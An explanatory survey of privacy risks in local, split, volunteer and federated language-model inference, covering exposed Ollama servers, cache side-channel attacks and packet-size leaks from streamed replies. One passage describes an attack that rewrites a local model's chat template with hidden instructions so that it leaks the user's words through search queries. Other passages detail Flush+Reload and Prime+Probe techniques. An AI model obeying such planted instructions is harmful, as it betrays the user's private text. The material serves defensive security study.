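# Privacy in distributed language-model inference: what running models locally or sharing parameters does and does not protect

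## Who can see what when a language model runs outside one company's servers?

Given a prompt, a large language model computes which words are likely to come next and builds a reply from them. Most people use one as a cloud service, where an app sends their words to a company's data centre and the company's machines send back an answer. Encryption in transit (TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser's address bar) hides the words from anyone watching the network, but not from the company, which has to decrypt them before the model can run. According to *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026), the company may then log the prompt for debugging, retain it, train on it, or hand it over in response to legal process.

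Distributed inference means running some or all of a language model outside a single company's servers. A phone or laptop can run the whole model, or it can run the first few layers and send the intermediate results to a server. Strangers can also pool their graphics cards to run a model together. Two related arrangements raise the same privacy questions. One uses servers whose hardware is meant to stop even their operator from reading the text. In the other, many devices help train a shared model without uploading what their owners wrote.

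Running a language model at home is no longer unusual. *As We May Search* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) reports over 52 million monthly downloads of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, and roughly 170,000 models in the file format that such programs use. Google's Chrome browser and Apple's devices also come with small models. Privacy is a common reason for choosing these arrangements, and each one hides the user's words from someone. How much that protects the user depends on who that party is and what it receives instead.

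### One sentence through a model

This example uses the sentence "My biopsy is on Friday and my sister does not know" and the model Gemma 4 E4B, one of the smaller models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The model is open-weight, which means anyone can download its parameters, the numbers set during training.

A tokeniser first splits the sentence into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The sentence becomes about 12 tokens, from a vocabulary of 262,144 entries. Because the vocabulary is public, anyone who sees the numbers can convert them back into the sentence.

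The model then uses each number to look up a row in a large table, the embedding matrix. In Gemma 4 E4B a row holds 2,560 numbers, going by the dimensions in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026). That row is the token's embedding, and anyone who has the table can use it to identify the token.

The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, 42 of them in this model. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs another of the same width, with information from earlier words mixed in, so the vector for "Friday" comes to depend on "biopsy". These intermediate vectors are called activations, or hidden states. If h₀ is the array of embeddings and Lⱼ is the j-th layer, then hⱼ = Lⱼ(hⱼ₋₁), and every hⱼ has 12 rows and 2,560 columns. Each layer's output therefore contains 30,720 numbers, which take up about 60 kilobytes at two bytes each, while the sentence itself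 takes up 51 bytes as plain text. It would be a mistake to think of an activation as a brief summary that omits the details, though its size alone does not prove that the words can be recovered.

Inside each layer, later tokens use two other vectors from each earlier token, its key and its value. Software keeps these in memory, in the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. For a conversation of 32,000 tokens, the cache takes 0.14 gigabytes in Gemma 4 E4B. A server can save time by reusing the cache when a new prompt contains the same text as an old one, so the cache may be kept after the request that produced it is finished. *CachePrune* (2026), a study of such reuse, raises a privacy concern because everything in the cache derives directly from somebody's prompt.

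After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for each of the 262,144 vocabulary entries, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next token.

A program could send out the user's words as tokens, embeddings, activations, a KV cache, output probabilities or the sampled reply. An observer may also learn something from the size and timing of what the program sends, without reading the content. A leak through timing, size or hardware behaviour is called a side channel.

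### Where the layers can run

On-device inference keeps all of these stages on the user's own hardware, but memory limits which models can run there. Compressed for mobile use, the parameters of Gemma 4 E4B fit in 2.3 gigabytes, while the largest Gemma 4 model needs 19.2 gigabytes even after compression. The large model scores 85.2% on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the small one scores 69.4%. Agyemang and colleagues found a related limit when they had a small local model sort synthetic prompts into those it could answer and those that needed the cloud. The model kept 94% of the prompts full of personal details on the device, but only 38% of those containing proprietary code.

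Agyemang and colleagues rate the privacy of local inference as perfect, since nothing leaves the device. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Local Privacy* that local processing is not necessarily confidential. Inside a local program, a prompt passes through parsers, a chat template, working memory, perhaps the app's stored history, and often a small server that other programs can contact. Each of these components handles the text by its own rules. The two groups differ mainly in where they draw the trust boundary. Agyemang and colleagues draw it around the laptop and trust everything on it, while Ibrahim and colleagues also consider observers inside the laptop, such as a browser extension running under the same user account.

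Split inference divides a model between the user's device and a server when the model is too large for the device or too valuable for its owner to release. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) describes the protocol. The device holds the embedding matrix and the first few layers, runs the prompt through them, and sends the resulting activations to the server. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the probabilities and selects the next token. It never receives the prompt as text, but it receives an activation for every token in the prompt. It also has the reply in plain text because it generates it, and the reply can reveal much of the prompt, as when it begins "Before your biopsy on Friday".

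A model can also be split across many volunteers' machines. In *Petals* (2022), an early system of this kind, each machine runs some of the model's layers and passes its activations to the next. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, cite speeds of about five tokens per second for such chains and treat the split between one device and one server as the two-machine case. *Petals* warns that whoever serves the first layers can use the incoming data to recover the user's tokens, and advises people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or set up a private network. The follow-up paper, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), repeats this warning. Newer systems such as *Parallax* (2025) have made volunteer networks faster.

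In some networks of strangers' computers, each machine runs the whole model. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a market that starts with models small enough for a single home graphics card, and states that the card's owner can read the prompts. It proposes to limit this exposure through a policy on where jobs run. Outside machines would get only jobs whose senders have agreed to it, and sensitive jobs would stay on hardware that the sender trusts or the operator runs.

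Another approach keeps the whole model on a server but runs it inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read. Before sending anything, the user's device checks an attestation, a signed hardware report that identifies the software running in the TEE. The model still processes unencrypted text inside the TEE, so the protection depends on the hardware. Cryptographic methods also let a server compute on text without decrypting it, but Agyemang and colleagues class them as research-stage.

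### When typed text becomes training data

Besides running inference, a device can store the words its owner types into a local model and train the model on them. If the device then shares the resulting parameters, information derived from those words leaves the device.

Google researchers first proposed training this way in 2016. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2017) named it federated learning and used the phone keyboard as one example. The text people type is well suited to training a model that predicts the next word, because the next word they type is the correct answer, but that text also includes their passwords and private messages.

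A round of federated learning runs as follows. The server picks a random fraction of the devices and sends them the current parameters. Device k trains on its own nₖ examples and arrives at altered parameters wₖ, which it sends back. The server then averages the results, giving more weight to devices with more data:

w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

where n is the total number of examples. In the simplest version each device takes a single training step, and then it can just as well send a gradient: a list with one entry per parameter, giving the direction and size of the change that would make the model fit the device's own text better. The general word for what the device sends is an update.

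The text stays where it is, and an update computed from it is sent. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that the update can never contain more information than the text and will generally contain much less. This is a weak guarantee, as they knew. They observed in a footnote that for a very simple model, whose only input is which words occur, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user has entered.

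Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, learns from its users this way. Google tells them that federated learning sends what it learns but not the text they type, and that it runs only while the phone is charging, on Wi-Fi and not in use. Xu and Zhang (2025) reported in *Synthetic and federated* that every production language model in Gboard that learns from user data now combines federated learning with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on leakage defined below.

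Federated fine-tuning applies the scheme to a language model that already exists. Xu and Zhang note that training large models on phones strains the computing power and bandwidth of current systems. One way round this is sparse parameter sharing, in which each device sends updates for only a small part of the parameters, often an adapter. The most common adapter method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves an existing weight matrix W as it is and learns a correction ΔW, written as the product of two thin matrices:

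W + ΔW = W + AB

Here W is d × k, A is d × r, B is r × k, and r is much smaller than d or k. (Many papers, including Qu and colleagues', swap the letters and write BA.) For a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix and r = 8, a full correction would have about 6.6 million entries, while A and B together have 40,960.

A prompt leaked during inference reaches only those who receive it at the time. Training can expose text more widely because it leaves traces of the text, perhaps very faint ones, in parameters that are sent to every device in the scheme and stay in use long afterwards.

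### What each observer receives

The possible observers are the provider, the other participants in a shared scheme, an eavesdropper on the network, other software on the user's machine, and anyone who later receives the trained weights. The table shows what reaches each of them when everything works as designed and nobody tries to reconstruct data from what they receive. It assumes that all connections are encrypted and includes an ordinary cloud service for comparison.

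| Arrangement | Provider or server operator | Other participants | Network eavesdropper | Other software on the user's machine | Recipients of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud service | Prompt and reply in plain text | None involved | Size and timing of traffic | Nothing, but runs beside prompt and reply | Nothing, unless the provider trains on prompts |
| All on the device | Nothing | None involved | Nothing | Nothing, but runs beside prompt, reply, activations and KV cache | Nothing |
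| Split inference | Activations for each prompt token; the reply in plain text | None involved | Size and timing of traffic | Nothing, but runs beside prompt, reply and early activations | Nothing |
| Volunteers, layers divided | No single operator | Activations; the machine with the final layer also has the reply's tokens | Size and timing of traffic | Nothing, but runs beside prompt and reply | Nothing |
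| Volunteers, whole job on one machine | The prompt, with a temporary copy where an audit needs one | Prompt and reply in plain text, on the machine that does the job | Size and timing of traffic | Nothing, but runs beside prompt and reply | Nothing |
| Server with a TEE | Encrypted text; size and timing of traffic | None involved | Size and timing of traffic | Nothing, but runs beside prompt and reply | Nothing |
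| Federated fine-tuning | Each device's update, or only the sum if a secure aggregation protocol combines them first | The combined parameters, round by round | Size and timing of traffic | Nothing, but runs beside the stored training text | Parameters trained on everyone's text |

The entries in the column for other software are similar because people type in plain text, so every arrangement starts with readable text on the user's machine. Running the model there adds activations and a KV cache to that exposed data. More than one row can apply to the same person. Someone who chats with a fully local model and lets it contribute to federated fine-tuning has the exposures listed in both the second row and the last.

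### Terms for measuring a leak

A party that receives an activation or an update does not directly see the text it was computed from. An inversion attack tries to reconstruct that text from activations, updates or outputs. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a candidate text or person and tries to learn only whether the training data included them. Even that may be harmful if the data came from one clinic's patients, because it could reveal that someone was a patient there.

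Many studies of such attacks assume an honest-but-curious party, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it receives. The server in Fan and Wang's study may not tamper with the tokens it returns, and the attacker in Qu and colleagues' study computes its layers correctly and only keeps a record. A party willing to cheat can also use any attack that works under this assumption, but a defence that holds under it may fail once somebody sends false data.

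Researchers often score reconstructions with ROUGE, which Lin (2004) devised to compare machine-written summaries with human ones. It measures how much two texts overlap in single words, short runs of words or, in the version called ROUGE-L, the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order. A score of 1 means complete overlap. ROUGE gives every word the same weight, however sensitive the word is. A reconstruction of the example sentence that has "birthday" for "biopsy" gets ten of its eleven words right, and so does one that has "but" for "and", although only the second reveals the biopsy.

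Successful attacks show how much leaks at least. Differential privacy (DP) works from the other end and limits how much can leak at most. It applies to a randomised procedure M, such as a training run with added noise, that turns a dataset into something fit for release. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in the presence of one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

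P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) bounds how far the released result can shift an observer's belief about whether a given record was in the data, and δ loosens that bound slightly. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, show that with δ = 0, an observer who starts at even odds can become at most 1/(1 + e^−ε) certain that the record was there, which is 52% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1. In language applications ε usually lies between 0.5 and 8, according to *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025). At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, so the guarantee is very weak. These limits are for the worst case, in which the observer knows every other record in the data, and real attackers may be far less certain.

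The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. It covers each message separately if a record is one message, and everything a person contributed if a record is one user, as in Gboard. In both cases, it limits only what the trained parameters reveal, so it doesn't protect a prompt that the same person types into someone else's server.

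## If the whole model runs on my device, where can my words still go?

When every layer of the model runs on the user's own device, no provider receives the prompt, so no provider can log it, train on it, lose it in a breach or hand it over under a court order. This includes the company that made the model. Google published the parameters of Gemma 4 E4B, but it learns nothing when someone types "My biopsy is on Friday and my sister does not know" into a copy on a laptop. This protection from providers holds as long as the program does all of its work on the device.

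Some programs that look local don't run the whole model on your device. Even when the model runs entirely on your laptop, copies of your prompt remain there, and other software, or occasionally a stranger on the internet, can reach them.

### Copies the user may not know about

Most chat programs save conversations so that people can return to them. Ollama's command-line program, for instance, keeps typed prompts in a history file. A program that answers questions about the user's documents usually also keeps an index of them. It cuts the documents into passages, computes a vector for each and stores the vectors in the index, normally with the passages themselves. If the user deletes a document, its text may stay in the index.

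Full-disk encryption protects these files from a thief who takes the laptop while it is off, but not from software that runs after the user has logged in. Backup programs also copy the chat history along with the user's other files. If the backup goes to a cloud service that holds the decryption keys, the company running the service can read the conversation, and a court can order the company to produce it. A court may also order the user to hand over the laptop.

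A local model has no information about events after its training, so many programs let it query a search engine. If the user asks about the biopsy, the model might search for how long results take, and the search company would receive the query and the user's network address. Online calendars, mail services and other tools also receive the model's requests and the user's address. The model writes these requests and may include more of the conversation than the service needs. An assistant that reads encrypted chats raises a related problem because it holds readable copies of other people's messages.

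Programs may also send telemetry, automatic reports to the developer about how people use the software. Ganglani (2026), in *Local LLM Privacy Risk*, recorded the network traffic of an Ollama installation and named telemetry from client programs as one of three ways such a setup leaks. The other two involve servers that outsiders can reach. A telemetry report may contain only a version number and a few usage counts, but the label "runs locally" describes only where the model runs, not what the program sends. One rough test is to disconnect the machine from the network. A fully local model keeps answering, and any feature that stops working needed a connection. The test won't detect a program that saves its reports and sends them later.

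### Model servers open to the internet

In many local setups, apps send their prompts to a small server that holds the model. By default, Ollama's server listens at 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same machine can reach, and it requires no password, which is reasonable while nobody else can connect. But people who want to use their home computer's model from a phone, or share one model with colleagues, can change a single setting to 0.0.0.0, which makes the server listen on all of the machine's network addresses.

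People can also expose their model server by accident. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, points to Ollama's example command for Docker, a tool that packages programs in containers. The command opens the server's port to other machines, and ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, doesn't block the traffic because Docker routes it around the firewall.

Estimates of how many Ollama servers are open to the internet vary widely. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), by the security company Cyera, put the number at about 300,000 in May 2026. Cornelißen reports that Rapid7, another security company, examined only 7,675 open Ollama servers in a scan on 10 November 2026.

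SentinelLABS's figure of 300,000 counts every host seen over most of a year, while Rapid7's figure of under 8,000 comes from a single day, so the difference is not evidence of a collapse. Of the hosts SentinelLABS saw, 36% appeared exactly once, and a persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

Cyera's estimate looks too high for any one moment. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI software of every kind in July 2026, up from 164,088 nine months earlier. The automation tool n8n accounted for 113,926 of them, more than twice as many as the next product, so every other product, presumably including Ollama, had fewer than 57,000. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) describes a separate count by Mysterium VPN, which found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints,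 only 2% of which required a login at the web-server level. The most plausible range seems to be thousands to tens of thousands of open Ollama servers at a time. Most people who run a local model don't have an exposed server, but those who do may not know it.

A stranger can use an open server's interface to list the installed models, run them, and load or create new ones, but the interface has no command for reading what other people typed. Rapid7 found signs of strangers on 4,209 (54.8%) of the 7,675 servers it studied, mostly model names that the owner was unlikely to have chosen. On 55 servers, the names contained encoded paths to password files and similar targets. According to Cornelißen, these paths show what the attackers were after but not that they got it.

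The risk to private text is greater when the open server belongs to a larger system that can search documents. A stranger may then be able to ask for a summary of the project roadmap, to use SentinelLABS's example. About 48% of the hosts in that study advertised models that could call tools, and 28% of the servers in Rapid7's scan had embedding models, which document search relies on. These figures don't prove that a stranger could reach any documents, because the index often sits in a separate application, which may have its own login.

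Software flaws can expose the prompts themselves. Cyera found one in Ollama that takes three requests and no password. The attacker first uploads a model file that declares far more data than it contains. When the attacker then tells Ollama to convert the file, the program reads past the end of the real data into whatever lies next in its memory, which can include other users' prompts and system passwords, and writes all of it into the new model. With the third request, the attacker has Ollama send that model to a server of their own. Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw. (Cyera also states that Ollama listens on all network addresses by default. This fits the Docker setup but conflicts with what SentinelLABS and Cornelißen report about an ordinary installation.)

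A user can be at risk without running a public server. Cross (2026), in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack*, describes how a malicious web page could take control of an Ollama server on the visitor's own network. On Windows, NVIDIA's agent software NemoClaw left the server listening beyond 127.0.0.1. The attack uses DNS rebinding, in which the page's domain name first points to the attacker's machine and then switches to the victim's. The browser treats both as the same website and lets the page send requests to the local server. The attacker could then rewrite the model's chat template, the text that wraps every prompt, to add hidden instructions that persist in all later conversations. If the model can search the web, the attacker could instruct it to put the user's words into its queries.

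For someone who uses the model on one machine, the remedy is to leave the server at 127.0.0.1, including in the Docker command, and to keep the software up to date. For remote use, Cornelißen recommends a private network or a gateway with its own login.

### Programs that divide work between the device and the cloud

Ollama can also run models in its own cloud, and these appear in the same list as the local ones, with ":cloud" in their names. On 79% of the servers in Rapid7's scan, the list included at least one cloud model. Choosing one sends the prompt to a provider, although the program looks the same. Setting OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1 turns off the cloud features.

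Other products deliberately combine local and cloud models, because the models that fit on a laptop are weaker than the best cloud models. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched one called hybrid compute on 1 September 2026. It runs on Apple silicon Macs as part of the company's agent platform, Computer. According to *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026), a large cloud model breaks the task into parts. It handles web research, long-range planning and heavy reasoning, and delegates work on private files to a smaller model on the Mac. The user can choose among three local models, including Google's Gemma E4B.

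Before anything leaves the Mac, a classifier that Perplexity calls the Privacy Gate scans it for names, addresses, account numbers and secrets. If it flags something, the user chooses whether to process that part locally or share it. Companies can instead set one sensitivity policy for all their staff, and their administrators can audit a record of what left each device.

A cloud model splits the job, a classifier on the Mac flags text that looks sensitive, and the user or employer decides what happens to the flagged text. Text the classifier misses goes to the cloud in readable form without the user getting that choice, and from then on the user depends on the provider's policies, as with any cloud service. An audit record may reveal the mistake later but can't bring the text back. Perplexity's Jon Staff, who leads the team that built the Mac app, pointed to an incognito mode, a training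 opt-out, and contracts under which the company retains no data, all of which limit what Perplexity does with text it has already received.

The biopsy sentence shows why the decision is hard. It contains no name, address or account number, so a detector that looks for these might well let it through. A legal question with the client's name removed can still reveal what the client plans to argue.

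Small error rates matter more in long tasks. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of sensitive passages (an invented figure, not Perplexity's measured rate) and its errors are independent. If an agent tries to send 50 such passages during a job, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. False alarms expose nothing, but they send work to the weaker model and interrupt the user with questions, and people who see many needless warnings may start to approve them without reading.

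### How another program can read tokens from the processor

Even if the model runs entirely on the laptop, the server listens only at 127.0.0.1 and the user saves no chats, a hostile program on the same machine may be able to recover some of the text from traces that running the model leaves in the hardware.

In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics chips (GPUs) from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. The affected chips did not clear a small working memory between jobs, so a second program could read what a language model had left there and piece together its reply. Apple fixed the flaw in its M3 and A17 chips, Qualcomm and Imagination released patches, and AMD announced an optional mode that clears the memory. The flaw now matters mainly for older devices that never got a fix. Later in 2024, Yang and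 colleagues proposed KV-Shield, a defence for the KV cache, which sits in GPU memory during a conversation. KV-Shield scrambles the order of the stored values and keeps the key to that order in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

More recent attacks use the processor's cache, and no single patch has stopped them. This cache, which is unrelated to the KV cache, is a small, fast memory on the chip that holds recently used data. A program can't see what another program has put there, but it can time its own reads, which take roughly ten times as long when the data has to come from main memory.

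Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, used this to watch the first step of inference, in which the software fetches a token's row from the embedding matrix. Local programs usually map the model file into memory instead of making a private copy. If a second program maps the same file, the operating system saves space by giving both programs the same physical memory. The attack then works like this:

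1. The spy program picks one address in each row of the embedding matrix and removes its contents from the cache.
2. It waits a moment while the model runs.
3. It reads each address and times the read.
4. A fast read means that the model has just fetched that row, so the corresponding token was in the prompt or the reply.

Researchers call this technique Flush+Reload. It reveals the reply as well as the prompt because each new token goes back into the model and is looked up in the same matrix. It also works when a GPU runs the rest of the model, provided the CPU still does the lookup.

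The model generates reply tokens one at a time and at a steady pace, so the spy sees them in order and can treat readings that don't fit that pace as probable noise. The model processes the prompt's tokens together, so the spy sees them out of order. For the biopsy sentence, the unordered tokens would be revealing enough. To recover full sentences, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on synthetic data. One turns the timed tokens into a clean reply, and the other uses that reply to put the prompt's tokens back in order.

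They tested the attack on a desktop computer with an Intel 13900K processor and an NVIDIA graphics card. The target was llama.cpp, the open-source engine inside Ollama and many other local programs, running at its default settings with five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters. Reconstructed replies averaged 0.96 on ROUGE-L, and reconstructed prompts averaged 0.86. Long prompts were reconstructed much less accurately. Prompts of about 20 tokens from one dataset scored between 0.87 and 0.92, while those of 180 to 209 tokens from another scored between 0.42 and 0.48.

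Gao and colleagues also report that the attack succeeded on 99.9% of prompts. They counted a reconstruction as a success if it was similar enough in meaning for most people in a survey to say that it captured the private content. In a separate experiment, they guessed the prompt from the recovered reply, without using the prompt's cache readings. By the same standard, this succeeded 95.8% of the time, compared with 99.7% with the readings. Most of the success therefore comes from the reply, which reveals what the question was about. The readings do help recover the exact wording, as ROUGE-L fell from 0.79 to 0.52 without them.

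The attack worked on all ten of the tested local programs when the model ran on the CPU, and on nine when it ran on a GPU. The exception, Hugging Face's Transformers, does the embedding lookup on the GPU, where this method can't observe it.

Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, attacked the final step, in which software turns the model's token numbers back into text by looking each one up in a table. This lookup happens on the processor no matter where the model itself runs. The table belongs to the victim's program alone, so the spy can't watch it with Flush+Reload. But the code that does the lookup usually sits in a library that the operating system shares between programs. The spy uses Flush+Reload on that code to learn when a lookup is about to happen, then switches to a cruder method, Prime+Probe. It fills the innermost cache with its own data, lets the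 victim run, and checks which parts have become slower to read because the victim's data has pushed out the spy's.

That cache has only 64 sections, called sets. If r is the token's number and E the size of a table entry in bytes, the lookup touches set

c = ⌊(r · E mod 4096) / 64⌋

where 4,096 is the size of a memory page in bytes and 64 is the amount the cache loads at a time. With 40-byte entries, for example, token 1,000 starts 40,000 bytes into the table. The remainder after division by 4,096 is 3,136, which gives set 49. Many other tokens give set 49 too. A vocabulary of 32,000 has about 500 tokens for each set, and one of 128,000 has about 2,000. With noise on top, a single reading says very little. When Weiss and colleagues trained a classifier to name the token from one reading, it was right less than 1% of the time.

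A sequence of readings is more useful than a single reading because the tokens have to form sensible text. Weiss and colleagues sorted the readings into 64 groups, gave each group a symbol and trained a language model to translate strings of symbols into English. To learn which readings go with which tokens, the spy first has to send its own prompts to the victim's server and watch the replies. About 250 requests to repeat chosen tokens were enough, and they took six minutes. The spy can hide its purpose by asking ordinary questions instead, but then it needs about 7,650 of them and three hours. If the server restarts, the spy has to start over.

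For full replies to general questions, another language model rated between 57% and 87% of the reconstructions as equivalent in meaning to the original. Its ratings were lenient. It accepted a reconstruction in which "Fibromyalgia and Chronic Fatigue Syndrome" had become "Cyanobacteria and fungi", so a person trying to learn someone's diagnosis would do worse than the percentages suggest. These tests also matched separately recorded cache readings to existing texts. When the researchers attacked a live agent, the popular open-source assistant OpenClaw, they recovered the meaning of the first 32 tokens in 30% of cases, compared with 62% in the corresponding lab test. The 30% figure is the better guide to what an attacker could do today.

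The two attacks need different things from the victim's machine, and the defences differ accordingly.

| | Gao and colleagues | Weiss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text recovered | Prompt and reply | Reply only |
| Access the spy needs | Permission to read the model file, or an operating system that merges identical memory pages | Permission to send prompts to the local server, and a place on the same processor core as the victim |
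| Main fix | Give the model a private copy of its file in memory | Turn off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share a core |
| Cost of the fix | 17% slower loading; about 32% more memory when two or more copies run | 25–35% lower performance |
| Other proposals | Control which programs may share the model's memory; reserve part of the cache for the model | Reshuffle the lookup table; restart the server often; partition the cache |

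None of these defenses is complete. A private copy doesn't help if the operating system later merges identical memory pages. Reshuffling the table or restarting the server only forces the spy to repeat its preparation. Processors that can reserve parts of the cache are mostly server chips, which few people have at home.

The two groups also disagree about how widely the embedding attack applies. Weiss and colleagues write that it fails when the whole model fits in GPU memory, as it often does. Gao and colleagues write that mainstream local programs look up embeddings on the CPU by default. Their attack worked on nine of ten GPU setups, which supports their view, at least for the versions they tested.

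### What the hostile program could read anyway

Both attacks require hostile software already running on the user's machine. The added risk from the cache depends on how much it exposes beyond what that software could already read. Timing can also leak text from a server that many customers share, in which case the attacker needs no access to the victim's device.

On an ordinary Windows or Linux computer, a program running under the user's account can usually open the user's files. If those files include the chat history, the program can read the exact text, including old conversations that a cache attack could never recover. It may also be able to record keystrokes or the screen, although some systems, such as macOS, require the user's permission first. An attacker with this access would have little reason to spend hours on noisy cache readings.

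The operating system normally stops one program from reading another's memory. The cache attacks get around this barrier, so they matter when the text exists only in memory or in files that the spying program can't read. The user might have turned history off, the chat program might encrypt its logs, or the spying program might run under another account on a shared workstation. It might also run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps an app away from other apps' files. Gao and colleagues imagine a harmless-looking app that people download from the Microsoft Store.

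Even in a sandbox, a spying app needs particular permissions. For one attack it must be able to read the model file, and for the other it must be able to contact the local server and choose which processor core it runs on. If it can do this but can't open the chat folder, the cache exposes text it couldn't otherwise read. Such cases are narrow, and most people who run a local model are probably more likely to have a conversation exposed through a saved log, a cloud backup or an open port. The cache makes up more of the remaining risk for someone who has already dealt with those, such as a journalist who keeps no history and runs every app in a sandbox.

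Running the model in a TEE on the device might shut the spy out. Many phones already have one, TrustZone, in their Arm processors. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs a whole language model inside TrustZone. Compared with a similarly optimised version outside TrustZone, it took on average 5% to 28% longer to produce the first token, depending on the model and the task, and generated later tokens 1% to 5% more slowly.

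But Wang and colleagues set out to stop people, including the phone's owner, from copying the vendor's model, whose parameters may have cost millions of dollars to develop. Their design also gives the user's text some protection, because the activations and the KV cache stay in secure memory and a spy can't map the decrypted embedding matrix as it can in Gao and colleagues' attack. The user still types the prompt and reads the reply in an ordinary app outside the TEE, though, and that app has both texts in readable form and can save them anywhere.

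## What does encrypted traffic to a remote model still reveal?

A user whose device cannot run a good enough model has to send the prompt to a server. TLS hides the words from the network but, unlike end-to-end encryption, not from the model provider, whose server holds the keys. Observers on the route, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, the internet provider or a government that taps the lines, can still see the size and timing of each message, which are unusually informative because of how chatbots send their replies. Other customers of the same server can't see this traffic, but they can learn something from how fast the server answers their own requests.

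### Packet sizes follow token lengths

Most chat services send each token of a reply, or each small group of tokens, as soon as it is ready, so that the user can start reading. This practice, streaming, produces a long series of small encrypted messages. The ciphers that TLS normally uses can encrypt data of any length without rounding it up, so the size of the text shows through. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation as

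size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. Suppose a chatbot replies "Your biopsy results usually take a week." It sends one token per message, and each message carries 100 bytes of fixed overhead.

| Token | Your | biopsy | results | usually | take | a | week | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, with any leading space | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
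| Bytes the eavesdropper sees | 104 | 107 | 108 | 108 | 105 | 102 | 105 | 101 |

The eavesdropper subtracts the 100 bytes of overhead to get the length of every token. Real overhead is about as easy to remove. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, measured a constant 102 bytes in the traffic of DeepSeek's web chatbot. The token lengths rule out most alternative sentences, but they don't identify the exact words, since "Your school reports usually take a week." produces the same eight numbers.

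Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, were the first to reconstruct text from token lengths. They trained a language model to translate a series of lengths into sentences, gave it context from the rest of the reply, and fine-tuned it on the target chatbot's writing style. It accurately reconstructed 29% of replies and got the topic right for 55%. The attack worked on ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot at the time. It needs the length of each token, and many services have since added random padding or grouped several tokens in one message. Later attacks need less detail and can work despite some of these changes.

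### Recognising a topic

McDonald and Bar Or, at Microsoft, tried to recognise one topic, the legality of money laundering, in traffic from 28 commercially available models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about it ("Is it illegal to clean dirty money?") and put each to every model 100 times. For comparison, they asked 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the size of each encrypted message and the time until the next one, trained classifiers on these numbers, and tested them on unseen versions of the question.

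Recall is the share of target conversations that a classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the target topic. McDonald and Bar Or scored classifiers by AUPRC, which averages precision over all levels of recall; a perfect score is 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Message sizes contributed most to these scores. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave 100%, while timing alone gave at most 64%. Google's Gemini models scored between 82% and 84%, and Amazon's Nova models between 71% and 78%.

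Someone monitoring a whole network would rarely encounter the target topic, so even a low false-alarm rate would produce more false alarms than correct detections. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target one. For 17 models they report 100% precision at 20% recall, which means an eavesdropper would find one in five target conversations with no false alarms. For eight of these models, including GPT-4o mini and Grok 2, precision stayed at 100% at 50% recall.

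The 100% precision is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is extrapolated from a much smaller test. The published figures are consistent with a test set of about 2,300 unrelated conversations, a fifth of those collected. One false alarm in 2,300 is about 4.3 per 10,000. If one conversation in 10,000 is a target, an eavesdropper with 50% recall finds half a target on average for every 4.3 false alarms, so precision is about 10%. Four of the models have a projected precision of 10.5% at that recall, so a single false alarm probably separates them from the eight with 100%. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively. They also expect real attackers to do better in some respects, because their classifiers kept improving with more training data and they did not test multi-turn conversations.

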